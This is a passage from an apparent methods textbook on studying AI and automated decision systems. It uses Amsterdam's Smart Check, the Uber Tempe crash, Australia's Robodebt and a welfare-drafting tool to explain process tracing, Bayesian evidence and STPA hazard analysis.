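Control shifted most clearly inside the city government, from the caseworkers who judged each application to the staff who designed the model. Applicants gained no new control. The Participation Council demanded an end to the project 20 months before Groot Wassink ended it, and he gave the results and his political critics as the reasons. This is good evidence of who got their way in the open decision. Officials had chosen the problem before the consultation, which also suggests agenda-setting. There is little sign that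 anyone had shaped what recipients wanted, because their representatives objected from the start.

Some of the pressure came from outside the city. An Amsterdam spokesperson said the national welfare system "creates distrust and obliges municipalities to punish", an obligation that a fairer model would not have changed.

Smart Check made the city easier to scrutinise. According to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*, Amsterdam immediately disclosed the code and documents that reporters requested, whereas other agencies had resisted for months or years. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so city staff ran tests that the reporters had written and gave them the totals. The reporters had to trust these figures, though they largely matched the city's internal reports. Anke van der Vliet, a member of the Participation Council, said that recipients had always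 known the old process was discriminatory. Building the model produced numbers that supported their claim. The city then returned to the old process and has repeatedly postponed a promised report on human bias.

### Whether the method assumes its conclusion

A sceptic may suspect that power analysts always find what they expect, that the powerful have gained. *Why Algorithms Remain Unjust* (Balch, 2024) gives some grounds for this suspicion. Balch follows the sociologist Erik Olin Wright in dividing power into state, economic and social power, the last of which comes from voluntary collective action. In a just arrangement, social power would dominate, but Balch concludes that economic power does, and that the development and use of algorithms are therefore unjust.

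Balch's argument makes contrary evidence hard to find. Balch treats free software as a form of social power but places it under economic power because large technology companies maintain or fund the main tools. Balch also treats state regulation as partly subordinate to economic power because companies lobby. Both points may be right, but a claim about the concentration of power across society needs a prediction that could fail. One such prediction is that governments will not stop large companies from selling their best models. The American order that made Anthropic withdraw two models in June 2026 would be only weak evidence against this prediction, since the models returned within three weeks.

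A researcher studying a single system can write down before deployment what would count as no shift in power. The same people as before would set the goals and be able to stop the process, staff would depart from the tool's advice whenever they would have decided differently without it, and applicants would win appeals as often and as quickly as before. If a year of records met these conditions, the researcher should report that the system had not shifted power, even if she disliked the system.

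A shift towards the weaker party would also leave evidence. Applicants might receive reasons for the first time and use them to get decisions overturned. Their representatives might gain a veto or the right to commission their own tests. If Amsterdam had paused the project when the Participation Council asked it to, that would have been strong evidence of such a shift.

If Smart Check had halved the number of needless investigations, applicants would have been better off, and that might have justified using it. But they would have been as exposed to the city's power as before, because the city could have lowered the cut-off the next month without asking them.

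A fall in appeals could mean that decisions had improved or that people had given up, so the researcher would also have to ask people who did not appeal why they didn't. Trust is also an unreliable measure of people's power. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* describes a study in which a hypothetical right of appeal raised benefit recipients' trust in AI only slightly. Such a right could still give recipients real power if appeals often succeeded, whether or not they trusted the system.

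## Case studies and process tracing: explaining a single failure

When Amsterdam stopped its Smart Check pilot, the official in charge gave both the results and his political critics as reasons. To find out which was decisive, a researcher would need a *case study*, a close study of one or a few instances that uses several kinds of evidence to explain how an outcome came about. Researchers often turn to case studies after an accident or a scandal, when they have to explain a single event that nobody can rerun.

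### What makes a case study more than a story

In addition to a chronology of events, a case study needs a precisely defined outcome, a reason for choosing the case, rival explanations, and evidence from several sources.

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving car that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across the road. "Why did the car not brake before it hit her?" is a better question than "Why did Uber's self-driving programme fail?", which is too vague for evidence to count for or against an answer. Asking why the human operator in the driver's seat did not brake would lead to different causes.

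The right case depends on what the researcher wants to learn. A *typical* case resembles most others and suits a study of how a common result arises. A *deviant* case, such as a hospital where doctors follow nearly every alert, departs from what a theory predicts and may reveal a factor the theory left out.

Other cases make good tests of a theory. In a *most-likely* case, conditions favour the theory, so a failure there is damaging. If careful design can make a welfare fraud model fair, it should have worked in Amsterdam, which had money, time and outside advice. In a *least-likely* case, conditions are against the theory, so a success counts for more. The theory that people defer too readily to automated advice would gain a lot of support if senior specialists deferred even when they had plenty of time to check the advice.

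Macrae (2022), in *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems*, chose the Uber crash because it was the first pedestrian death involving an autonomous vehicle and had an unusually detailed public record. The choice is sensible because most explanations can't be tested when the evidence is thin. But neither reason makes the crash typical, so the study cannot show how often the same causes occur elsewhere.

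Rival explanations can both be true. *Teaching Process Tracing* (2011) calls two explanations "coincident" if they work independently to produce the outcome, so evidence for one does not test the other. The operator's inattention and the software's design could both have contributed to Herzberg's death, and proving that one did would not rule out the other.

*Triangulation* means checking a finding against different sources or methods. It works best when the sources would be wrong for different reasons. A company's safety review and a former employee's complaint are likely to err in opposite directions, so their agreement is strong evidence. Three news stories that rely on the same unnamed employee count as one source.

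### Testing explanations against evidence

*Process tracing* means testing rival explanations of a case against evidence about each step that led to the outcome. Collier (2011), in *Understanding Process Tracing*, stresses that it begins with description, because explaining a sequence of events requires an accurate picture of each one. He then sorts evidence into four tests by how much passing strengthens an explanation and how much failing weakens it.

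The Uber case raises a good question to try them on: did Uber remove its software's ability to brake in an emergency for road safety or for passengers' comfort? According to press reports that Macrae cites, Uber introduced "rider-experience metrics" in November 2017 that allowed one bad experience per ride. It removed the emergency braking a few days later. The justification was safety, because sudden braking can surprise other road users.

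An explanation must pass a *hoop test* to survive, but passing does not confirm it. If comfort was the reason, the concern about comfort should have come before the change. It did, so the comfort explanation survives. But the same order of events would be unsurprising if safety was the reason.

A *smoking-gun test* checks for evidence that would strongly support an explanation if found, but whose absence would barely weaken it. For the comfort explanation, this could be a message telling engineers to disable braking to meet the new metric. Managers often give such instructions aloud, so the lack of a written message would mean little.

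Most evidence is weaker than this and is only a *straw in the wind*, which makes an explanation somewhat more or less likely without confirming or eliminating it. One example is the report that the unit's leaders wanted to impress Uber's new chief executive on a test drive. A *doubly decisive* test, which confirms one explanation and eliminates the others, is rare. Complete and candid minutes of the meeting where Uber made the decision might provide one.

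### The arithmetic of evidence

Bayes' rule gives the size of each change in belief:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

The *prior odds* are the odds that the explanation is true before the researcher considers the evidence, and the *posterior odds* are the odds afterwards. The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of the evidence if the explanation is true, divided by its probability if the explanation is false.

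Suppose the researcher initially gives the explanation even odds, or a 50% chance, of being true. She then finds an email that she would expect with probability 0.6 if the explanation is true and 0.1 if it is false. The likelihood ratio is 6, so the odds become 6 to 1, a probability of about 86%.

Suppose an explanation has a 0.95 probability of passing a hoop test if it is true and a 0.5 probability if it is false. If we start out 50% confident in the explanation, passing multiplies the odds by 1.9 and raises our confidence to about 66%. Failing multiplies the odds by 0.1 (0.05/0.5) and lowers it to about 9%. The table gives illustrative figures for all four tests, also starting from 50%.

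| Test | Probability of the evidence if true | If false | Belief after finding it | Belief after not finding it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | 0.6 | 0.4 | 60% | 40% |
| Hoop | 0.95 | 0.5 | 66% | 9% |
| Smoking gun | 0.2 | 0.01 | 95% | 45% |
| Doubly decisive | 0.95 | 0.01 | 99% | 5% |

The probabilities usually come from the researcher's judgement. She might estimate how many of ten companies that made such a change for comfort would have left an email about it. Sometimes she can improve the estimate, for instance by checking how often Uber's engineers recorded their reasons for other changes.

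These numbers are rough estimates, and the answer can depend heavily on them. If the probability of the email under the rival explanation were 0.3 rather than 0.1, the result would fall from 86% to 67%. If the researcher also started at 20% instead of 50%, it would fall to 33%. She should therefore report a range, and preferably write down her probabilities before she looks for the evidence. The arithmetic is most useful for locating a disagreement, because it lets two researchers see whether they differ about the starting odds or about how strongly the email supports the explanation.

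Researchers can multiply likelihood ratios only if each piece of evidence adds something new. Passing the hoop test and finding the email would give a combined ratio of 1.9 × 6 = 11.4, or a probability of about 92%, but a second email quoting the first adds almost nothing. Collier also warns against treating the four tests as rigid, because the same evidence can be a straw in the wind to one researcher and a smoking gun to another who knows the setting better. In a 2019 addendum, he recommends later Bayesian work that replaces the four categories with a continuous scale.

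### The Uber crash

The sensors detected Herzberg in good time, and the problem was what the software did next. A common short explanation of her death wrongly says that the sensors misclassified a pedestrian. Macrae gives the sequence of events, based on the federal investigation.

| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The system detected Herzberg, then kept switching between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other" |
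| 1.5 | It classified her as a stationary "other" object and slightly altered the car's planned motion |
| 1.2 | It classified her as a bicycle, identified an emergency, and began a one-second delay meant to screen out false alarms |
| 0.2 | The delay ended and an alarm sounded, but the software could not brake hard once a crash was imminent |

The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

By 1.2 seconds before impact, the misclassification no longer mattered much, because the software had identified an emergency. The car was travelling at 39 mph, and police calculated that Herzberg needed to walk another 2.1 feet to be clear of it, which takes about half a second. If the car had braked hard at once, slowing by 7 metres per second every second, it would have reached her path about 0.8 seconds later than it did, and she would probably have been clear. Even if the brakes had taken a quarter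 of a second to engage, the car would have been moving at about 19 mph when it reached her. The delay and the missing emergency braking are therefore part of the explanation, regardless of how the software classified her.

Macrae looked for causes further back, using 48 public documents: 18 from the federal investigators, 7 from Uber (including its safety reviews) and 23 press reports. He coded them much as Sandhu's team at Duke coded its interviews, revising his categories until they accounted for the failures described in the documents. He then compared the result with existing theories of accidents. This produced 24 patterns of failure in five domains of risk.

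| Domain | What it concerns | What it adds to "the sensors misclassified a pedestrian" |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | How the parts interact | Each new classification discarded the record of Herzberg's movement, so the software could not predict her path |
| Organisational | Supervision, staffing and oversight | Uber had no safety management system and had cut the operators in each car from two to one |
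| Technological | What the equipment can and cannot do | Uber had disabled the car's built-in Volvo emergency braking while its own software was driving |
| Epistemic | What the organisation knows and fails to learn | Operators regularly met pedestrians crossing away from crossings, but the software still handled them poorly |
| Cultural | Shared values and assumptions | Managers prized miles driven and assumed that one person could stay alert for hours |

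Considering the organisational and cultural domains makes it harder to blame the operator alone. She was looking away from the road for about a third of the journey, and her phone was streaming a television programme. But Uber relied on her attention as its main safeguard and did not routinely check whether operators were watching the road, even though each car had an inward-facing camera.

The evidence is stronger for some domains than for others. The technical sequence comes from federal investigators, who had the car's data. They also established that the Volvo system would probably have prevented a fatal collision, so disabling it passes the most useful test of a supposed cause, which is whether the outcome would have been different without it. Much of the evidence for the epistemic and cultural domains comes from press interviews with current and former staff, and more steps separate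 these factors from the crash. Pressure to drive more miles reportedly contributed to the decision to use one operator, and a second operator might have noticed Herzberg.

The number of patterns also isn't a count of causes, since the one-second delay appears in both the structural and the technological domain. Coding of this kind collects plausible contributing factors but, unlike process tracing, does not test each against a rival explanation. Macrae calls the framework provisional.

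### Robodebt and the power to compel documents

Macrae had to work with what others had made public. Australia's Robodebt scheme shows what an inquiry can establish when it can force a government to hand over its files. The scheme ran from 2015 to 2019 and automated the recovery of supposed welfare overpayments. It used no machine learning, and its crucial step was a simple division.

Welfare entitlement in Australia depended on a person's actual income in each fortnight, but the tax office's figures from employers often covered a whole year. If a recipient did not explain a mismatch, the system spread the employer's figure evenly over the period. Suppose a student earned $13,000 in 13 fortnights, lost the job, and properly claimed benefits for the other 13. Averaging gives her $500 in every fortnight, so she appears to have hidden income the whole time she was on benefits. A more sophisticated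 algorithm would not have fixed this, because the law required fortnightly income, which cannot be worked out from an annual total.

According to the overview of the royal commission's findings reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), 99,404 people, or 76% of those who had been through the online system, had debts based on averaging by late January 2017. The government eventually refunded $746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off $1.751 billion in debts.

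An unlawful method may have got through government because nobody noticed the legal problem, or because officials noticed it and kept it out of key papers. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who handles complaints about government, investigated in 2017. The social services department supplied a new legal opinion that supported averaging, but left out a 2014 opinion that cast doubt on it. When the Ombudsman pressed for earlier advice, officials sent the 2014 opinion with an explanation that the royal commission later found to be untrue. The Ombudsman reported that the system's rules reflected the law, and ministers cited this report to defend the scheme.

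The royal commission obtained over 958,000 documents and heard 115 witnesses, according to its *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, so it could put the papers in order. In late 2014 the department's own lawyers warned that averaging might not be consistent with the law. In February 2015 ministers received a briefing that the plan would need new legislation. By 3 March the draft proposal for Cabinet stated that no legislation was needed and did not mention averaging. These papers are smoking-gun evidence against the idea that nobody had noticed the legal problem, because they would hardly exist if that were true. The commission said it quoted emails and briefs at length because there was so little direct evidence of what happened.

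The papers were less conclusive about what people believed. A second inquiry, the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), examined six people referred by the royal commission. After 35 days of private hearings, it found that two senior officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, one by misleading another department in 2015 and the other by misleading the Ombudsman in 2017. It cleared the other four. The royal commission had not found it credible that anyone closely involved could believe the plan no longer needed legislation. The anti-corruption commission accepted that several officials did come to believe this, partly because staff had long used averaging when they could find no better information.

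Compulsory powers also do not guarantee that a record exists. The anti-corruption commission ordered the consultancy PwC to produce any record of an instruction not to finish a report on the scheme. PwC produced eight documents, and none recorded such an instruction. If there was a 70% chance that a real instruction would have left no trace, finding no record lowers the probability that one was given from 50% to only about 41%. Compulsion can also hinder prosecution. Key admissions from the investigation were inadmissible in criminal proceedings, and the commission judged the remaining evidence insufficient to prosecute either official.

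### Hindsight

Once people know an outcome, they tend to overestimate how predictable it was. A few days before Herzberg's death, an Uber manager recommended that the company "not drive the cars more than is necessary". This recommendation now looks like a clear warning. To judge how clear it was then, a researcher would need to know how many similar warnings Uber's managers received and how many were not followed by an accident.

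The best protection is to reconstruct what each person could see at each date. The National Anti-Corruption Commission did this for Scott Morrison, the minister who took the proposal to Cabinet and later became prime minister. The proposal was one of 51 in his portfolio's budget submission, and ministers relied mainly on the finance department's summaries. The commission concluded that he had no reason to suspect the proposal was misleading. It also quoted the judge in the recipients' class action, who advised that a "stuff-up" is usually a better explanation than a conspiracy. In Bayesian terms, this is a prior in favour of blunders, which good evidence can overcome, as it did in the findings against the two officials.

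Allowing for hindsight can go too far and excuse people who had been warned. In December 2016 Australia's main welfare advocacy body wrote to the minister for human services that averaging was producing wrong debts, but the government kept using it for almost three more years. The hindsight objection is therefore a much stronger defence of decisions made in early 2015 than of those made after the letter, when nobody needed hindsight to see the problem.

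### Choosing only failures

Researchers who study only disasters may mistake ordinary conditions for causes. Suppose 10 of 100 developers of self-driving cars have had a serious crash, and 9 of those 10 were under strong pressure to launch. A study of only those 10 would look the same however common the pressure was among the other 90. If 81 of the 90 were also under pressure, the share is 90% in both groups, and pressure does not help explain which developers had crashes. If only 27 of the 90 were, then 25% of the developers under pressure had a crash, compared with less than 2% of the rest.

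The objection is decisive against general claims drawn from a single failure, but it has less force against a claim about one event. For example, the claim that the Volvo system would probably have saved Herzberg does not depend on how many other companies disabled similar systems.

To support a general claim, the researcher has to study successes as well as failures. Macrae reports one such comparison. Uber's staff had no authority to ground test cars they thought unsafe, although staff at other developers reportedly had that authority as standard practice. A researcher could follow this up by finding out whether they ever used it. Robodebt can be compared with the process that preceded it, in which compliance officers reviewed about 20,000 mismatches a year and contacted recipients, and if necessary employers, before raising a debt. But the royal commission identified five major differences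 between the two processes, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of any one of them.

*Near misses*, events that could have caused harm but didn't, are often more informative because their conditions are so similar to those of the failure. One Uber test car drove onto the pavement, and another nearly caused a collision with a vehicle in the next lane. Analysts can ask what prevented the harm. If an alert operator did so each time, the cars relied on the same protection that failed in Tempe. Staff reportedly did not review these events for several days, until a manager insisted.

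Public databases of AI incidents could help researchers look beyond a single case, but their records are limited. Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, note that the best-known databases rely on voluntary public submissions and often lack the details needed to learn from an incident. Most of the top contributors to one leading database come from civil society rather than from the companies that hold the internal records, so the entries reflect what outsiders notice. An offensive chatbot reply is easy to report, but a rejected job applicant may never learn that software was involved. The databases also don't record how often people used each system without trouble, so a rising number of incidents could mean more harm, more use or more reporting.

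Mandatory reporting would help, but as of November 2025 only China, the European Union, California and South Korea had adopted it specifically for general-purpose AI. Penalties can also discourage people from volunteering information. To address this in American aviation, NASA, which does not regulate airlines, runs a confidential reporting system for the regulator.

Reports of small failures are of little use unless someone connects them. Members of Australia's administrative tribunal repeatedly cancelled Robodebt debts because income averaging alone could not prove that people owed them. The department corrected those individual cases but otherwise ignored the rulings. This was easier because the tribunal did not publish them. The Robodebt Royal Commission recommended that the tribunal's successor publish first-instance social security decisions that involve significant conclusions of law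 or affect policy.

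## Hazard analysis of organisations and their AI systems

The Robodebt inquiries explained a failure after it had done damage, whereas hazard analysis is meant to find such failures beforehand. An analyst starts with a loss that people want to avoid and works out how an organisation and its software could together cause it. Safety engineers developed the method for aircraft, power stations and similar machinery, and researchers now apply it to AI.

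### Reliability and safety

A component is *reliable* if it consistently does what its specification requires. A system is *safe* if it avoids the losses that people have decided to prevent. Robodebt's software was reliable because it averaged annual incomes exactly as officials intended, but it produced unlawful debts. Dobbe reports that the engineer Nancy Leveson traced nearly all the serious software accidents of a twenty-year period to flawed requirements rather than coding errors.

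An unreliable component can also be part of a safe system. Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, gives the example of weather forecasts in aviation, which are sometimes wrong, but pilots receive live measurements and train for sudden changes. His opposite example is facial recognition, because greater accuracy makes it more dangerous if its users want to persecute a group.

Dobbe was responding to the International AI Safety Report, which 96 experts published in January 2025. Its glossary defines a system as one or more models plus components such as a user interface or content filters. This definition leaves out the user and the organisation. The glossary defines safety mainly as the avoidance of harmful outputs. Dobbe objects that these definitions reduce safety to the reliability of a model. The report recommends a system safety approach, but not in its executive summary,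 and it concentrates on technical remedies.

Dobbe's criticism of the definitions is fair, but his argument doesn't support his further claim that "safe general-purpose AI" is an oxymoron. He shows that nobody can certify a general-purpose model as safe without knowing how it will be used. Such a model can still be part of a system that is safe enough for one job, as the trial of Penda's AI Consult suggests. Some hazards may also come from the model itself, whichever organisation uses it.

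### Leveson's method, applied to a benefits tool

Leveson's System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) treats accidents as failures of control. "Control" here means anything that keeps a system within safe limits, including a law or a manager's instruction. The method has four steps. Suppose a city uses a language model to read welfare applications and draft decisions, which a caseworker then signs or changes.

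The analyst begins by naming *losses and hazards*. Losses could include an eligible person going without benefits, or someone the city wrongly refused being unable to get the decision corrected. A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to a loss if conditions are unfavourable, such as the office refusing people on the basis of old income records. This would harm an applicant who has just lost a job, but not one whose income has stayed the same. The analyst then turns the hazard into a constraint that rules it out. In this case, the office must not refuse anyone until somebody has confirmed that the income record is current.

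Next, analysts *record who directs and informs whom*. They usually draw a diagram with the most powerful bodies at the top, but a table can hold the same information.

| Who directs | Whom or what | By what means | What they learn in return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator and courts | The city | Orders and rulings | Cases that applicants bring |
| City council | Office manager | Budget, approval of the tool | Costs, a yearly report |
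| Office manager | Caseworkers | Daily targets, rules for changing drafts | Number of decisions signed |
| Caseworker | An applicant's claim | Grants, refuses or asks for evidence | The draft, the file, complaints about that case |
| Software company | The drafting tool | Updates | Technical error logs |

As the last column shows, complaints reach the caseworker who handled the case, but neither the manager nor the software company learns how many drafts were wrong.

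The analyst then *looks for unsafe actions*. An instruction can be unsafe because it is missing, wrongly given, given at the wrong time, or in force for too long or too briefly. The table applies these four categories to one action by a caseworker and one by the manager.

| Kind | Caseworker suspends a payment during a check | Manager has a second person review refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | Lets an excessive payment continue, so the recipient builds up a debt | Orders no review while the tool is new |
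| Wrongly given | Suspends a correct payment because the tool misread a payslip | Orders a review only of decisions that depart from the draft |
| Mistimed | Suspends the payment before the recipient has had time to reply | Starts the review a month after a faulty update |
| Wrong duration | Forgets to resume the payment after the check | Ends the review just before the benefits law changes |

Finally, the analyst *writes the scenarios* that could lead to these actions. Suppose a caseworker has 480 minutes to deal with 40 drafts. Signing a draft takes 10 minutes, but changing one takes 30 because the caseworker has to justify the change to a quality team. The caseworker can change at most four drafts and still finish on time, since 36 × 10 + 4 × 30 = 480. If six drafts are wrong, the caseworker must sign two of them unchanged or miss the target, even after noticing all six errors.

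The errors might come from an income register that employers update once a month. The tool then applies the law correctly to the figures it has, the employers update the register on time and the caseworker meets the target. Every part meets its specification, but eligible people still lose their benefits. A better language model would not help. The scenario points to three other requirements: the tool should show the date of each income record, the quality team should check a sample of unchanged drafts, and the manager's target should count a changed draft as three signed ones.

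### What the method found in a Dutch city

De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026), in *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, used STPA to analyse a similar tool, Avola, which helps caseworkers in an unnamed Dutch city decide who is eligible for benefits. Avola applies written legal rules and does not learn from data. The researchers interviewed city staff, then asked six people from the city, the municipal ombudsman's office and two civil society organisations to correct a map of the system. The researchers used the corrected maps in their analysis.

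The city's entry in its public algorithm register mentions a caseworker who makes the final decision, a complaints procedure, and assessments of privacy and fundamental rights. The analysis suggested that these safeguards could fail together. The city did not track error rates, and its rights assessment described errors as "so marginal that no number can be attached". Complaints went to the caseworker responsible for the case, so a pattern of mistakes might never reach the developer. The assessment mentioned legal tests of the software without describing them, which would hinder an ombudsman investigating a complaint and leave an organisation that wanted to sue without evidence.

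City staff added the politicians who approve such tools, and civil society staff asked whether the assessments still applied to the current version of Avola. The ombudsman's staff added the least, but one of them pointed out that the meeting between citizen and caseworker was "the only human connection" on the map.

These scenarios describe what could happen, and de Troya and colleagues found no evidence that Avola had violated anyone's rights. Their participants included no caseworkers or benefit applicants, so the study cannot show whether caseworkers accept Avola's mistakes. An ethnographer could find this out by observing them at work. The hazards went beyond what the register disclosed, but the register disclosed little, and ordinary interviews might have revealed some of them.

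### Comparison with other methods

A fairer test is to apply two methods to the same system. In *Beyond the ML Model*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023) compared STPA with Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA), an older technique for improving reliability. Unlike STPA, FMEA includes an estimate of likelihood. The analyst lists how each step could fail, scores each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, and multiplies the scores to set its priority. A failure with scores of 8, 3 and 5 gets 120 out of a possible 1,000.

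The researchers applied both methods to three stages of an image generator: the preparation of training data, the combination of the model with filters, and use by an artist. Each analysis of a stage took 10 to 12 hours. Across the three stages, the researchers identified 47 possible failures with FMEA and 47 unsafe actions with STPA. Both methods revealed that a filter for non-English text might remove new English words, many of which come from marginalised groups. For the training data, only STPA revealed that the team responsible for ethical requirements might send them to the product team too late to be useful.

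STPA could find this problem because its diagram includes the teams, but an FMEA that listed "send requirements to the product team" as a step could have found it too. The same person led both analyses, so ideas from one could have carried over to the other. Nobody has checked which of the predicted problems occurred.

*From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) analysed three more systems, including a sepsis alert for premature babies in the Netherlands. Officially, the alert advises a doctor, who makes the decision. But if a hospital requires doctors to use it, the alert constrains the doctor and belongs higher in the diagram. A test of the alert's accuracy would give the same result whether or not its use is required. The study also found that retraining or wider use can change what an AI system does faster than the organisation changes its safeguards, a cause of loss that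 is rare in older machinery.

Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) used public documents to model a typical company that develops AI in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*. They found four responsibilities with no named owner, including incident reporting and the authority to pause a system. They also found someone named who could expand a model's deployment, but nobody who could reduce it. Companies may have assigned these responsibilities internally, so the findings cover only what outsiders can verify.

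Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that other analysts would plausibly draw a different structure and find different hazards. This is a serious weakness if a company wants to claim it has found every important hazard. Two teams could analyse the same system independently and compare the hazards they find. A large overlap would be reassuring, though both teams could still miss the same hazard.

Evidence that STPA prevents accidents in AI systems is scarce. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) cites a Google pilot in which two engineers worked part-time for five months on the reliability of an online service. They found defects that, if caught early, would probably not have led to at least four major incidents. This is encouraging given how little work it took, but Google made the estimate in hindsight.

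### Gradual drift and normal accidents

An STPA describes an organisation at one moment, but the organisation's safeguards may weaken afterwards. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied how this happened at NASA before the space shuttle Challenger was lost. On 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, argued against launching the next morning because cold weather might cause rubber seals called O-rings to fail. Managers overruled them. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven astronauts.

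Vaughan found that engineers had openly recorded damage to the shuttle's O-rings on earlier flights. Each time the shuttle returned safely, the damage seemed more acceptable, until those who wanted a delay had to prove that a launch was unsafe. Vaughan called this process the *normalisation of deviance*: people come to regard a departure from a safety standard as normal because no disaster follows it. She did not find that managers had knowingly risked lives.

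The shuttle's 24 earlier missions were weaker evidence of safety than they seemed. If the chance of disaster was 1 in 25 per flight, the probability of 24 successes was 0.96²⁴, or about 38%. If the chance was 1 in 1,000, the probability was about 98%, only 2.6 times as high.

Something similar could happen in the benefits office. At first, a second person reviews every refusal and rarely changes one. When a backlog builds up, the manager cuts the reviews to one refusal in ten, sees no increase in complaints, and then ends them. But a lack of complaints, like a fall in appeals, may only mean that people have given up.

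The manager could reply that the office had learned which checks were unnecessary. Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, suggest looking at what prompts an organisation to change its rules. Changes made in response to new safety information would indicate learning, while changes made in response to competition would indicate normalisation of deviance. In the benefits office, a researcher could check whether each cut to the review followed a measured fall in errors or a rise in the backlog.

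Barkett and colleagues argue that AI developers face the same conditions NASA did: pressure to deliver, past success treated as proof, information that stays within one department, and weak independent oversight. They concede that the public evidence is equally consistent with companies learning under difficult conditions. Their argument therefore gives a reason to investigate the drift but does not establish that it is happening.

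Charles Perrow, also a sociologist, explained disasters differently in *Normal Accidents* (1984). He argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that combine *interactive complexity*, in which parts affect one another in ways operators cannot foresee, with *tight coupling*, in which one event quickly leads to the next, leaving little time to intervene. His main example was the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A relief valve stuck open, the instruments gave confusing and partly contradictory readings, and the operators acted on a mistaken idea of what was happening in the reactor.

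In Vaughan's account, people had seen the warning signs for years and had come to interpret them as harmless, whereas Perrow argues that nobody could have recognised the dangerous combination in time, however careful the staff were. Both explanations can apply to the same accident. Barkett and colleagues point out that the operators at Three Mile Island had spent years handling small faults with informal workarounds, which had become standard practice.

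Vaughan's explanation suggests giving safety staff the independence and authority to stop a risky decision, while Perrow's suggests making the system simpler or slower, because extra safeguards can add complexity. If refusing a family benefits automatically cancelled their housing support the same night, one outdated income record could do a lot of damage before anyone noticed. A week's delay between the two decisions would loosen the coupling.

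Leveson is more hopeful than Perrow. As Dobbe explains, she believes systems tend to drift towards greater risk but that organisations can predict the drift and detect it early. The benefits office could monitor the share of drafts that caseworkers change. If that share fell from 10% to 3% while a checked sample still showed that 15% of drafts were wrong, caseworkers would be letting more errors through.

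### Lessons from other industries

*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) identifies six lessons that organisations keep failing to learn. They underestimate risks, reward growth more than caution, constantly rush, discourage bad news, assume that safe components make a safe system, and push responsibility down to operators.

Silicon Valley Bank is an example of an organisation that discouraged bad news. Its risk department found in a stress test that a rise in interest rates would endanger the value of the bank's bonds, and then changed core assumptions in the risk model. About two and a half years later, after rates had risen, the bank sold bonds at a loss, which set off the run that destroyed it. A better test would not have been enough, because the bank already had the information it needed.

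Boeing's 737 MAX shows the effect of incentives. Under commercial pressure, Boeing argued to regulators that a flight control subsystem was safe because it had worked in a military tanker. The MAX version differed in important ways, which pilots did not know about, and it relied on a single sensor. Two of the aircraft crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019. A city could make the same mistake if it accepted a benefits tool because the tool had worked well in another city with different rules and more caseworkers.

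Kroll and colleagues chose only failures as cases, which limits what they can prove about causes, but the lessons are still useful when an analyst draws the control structure. She can ask who would find out that the tool was making mistakes, and whether that person could stop its use without suffering for it.

Kroll and colleagues warn that managers cannot create a safety culture simply by announcing one. They also cite experiments in which an assigned devil's advocate had little effect when the dissent was not genuine or colleagues regarded it as an exercise. An official critic also needs access to information and protection from retaliation, and the organisation has to agree in advance what will happen when the critic objects.

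### A variable for sociotechnical alignment

STPA identifies hazards but does not say how large the risk is. A common way to express risk is to list each accident scenario *s* with its likelihood *f* and its consequences *c*. In December 2025, *The Missing Variable* proposed adding a factor for how well the technology, the people and the organisation work together:

*R* = *STA* × {⟨*s*ᵢ, *f*ᵢ, *c*ᵢ⟩}, for *i* = 1 to *n*.

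*STA* stands for sociotechnical alignment and is greater than 0 and at most 2. A value below 1 means that good alignment reduces the risk, and a value above 1 means that poor alignment increases it. It combines estimates of technical factors (such as how clearly developers explain the system's limits), human factors (such as operators' competence and trust) and organisational factors (such as training and safety culture).

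The paper's example is a station that refuels ships with liquid hydrogen. An AI system predicts whether leaking hydrogen will reach a flammable concentration within 200 seconds, so that operators can act before an automatic shutdown. Adding software to monitor the AI system and check its inputs would lower the risk calculated with the usual equation, because the system would miss fewer leaks. But if nobody explained the new software to the operators, they might misread its warnings or lose track of what to do. The new variable would reflect this problem.

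The concern is reasonable, but the formula has several problems. Multiplying a list of scenarios by a number has no clear meaning, and the paper says only that the multiplication sign "indicates interaction". If *STA* multiplies the likelihood, a scenario's probability could rise from 0.6 to 1.2. The factor is also the same for every scenario, although training might prevent one kind of accident and have no effect on another.

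The upper limit of 2 is also arbitrary. Suppose 50 of 1,000 draft decisions in the benefits office are wrong. If caseworkers catch 90% of the errors, 5 wrong decisions go out, and if they catch 50%, 25 go out. If the first case counts as sufficient alignment, with a value of 1, the second would need a value of 5.

A new variable could also count the same factors twice, because a careful estimate of how often operators will miss a warning already reflects their training and workload. The paper accepts that the usual equation can include such factors implicitly, but argues that analysts may then neglect them. Analysts could address this without a new variable by making the operators' response a separate step in each scenario, with its own probability.

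Nobody can yet measure *STA*. Some of its components are measurable, such as operators' scores on a test of the system's limits, but the paper gives no rule for combining or weighting them, and it calculates no value for the hydrogen station. It acknowledges the difficulty of measurement and the lack of validation. One could instead estimate *STA* from results. If the usual equation predicted 10 wrong refusals a month and the office made 15, *STA* would be 1.5. But that figure would also reflect any other errors in the prediction, such as an underestimate of the model's error rate.

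A proper test would need many offices that use the same tool. Two teams would rate each office's alignment independently, before seeing its results. If the teams' ratings agreed, and the offices with worse ratings later made more errors than the usual equation predicted, the variable would be measuring something real.

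## Pretrial risk scores examined by several methods

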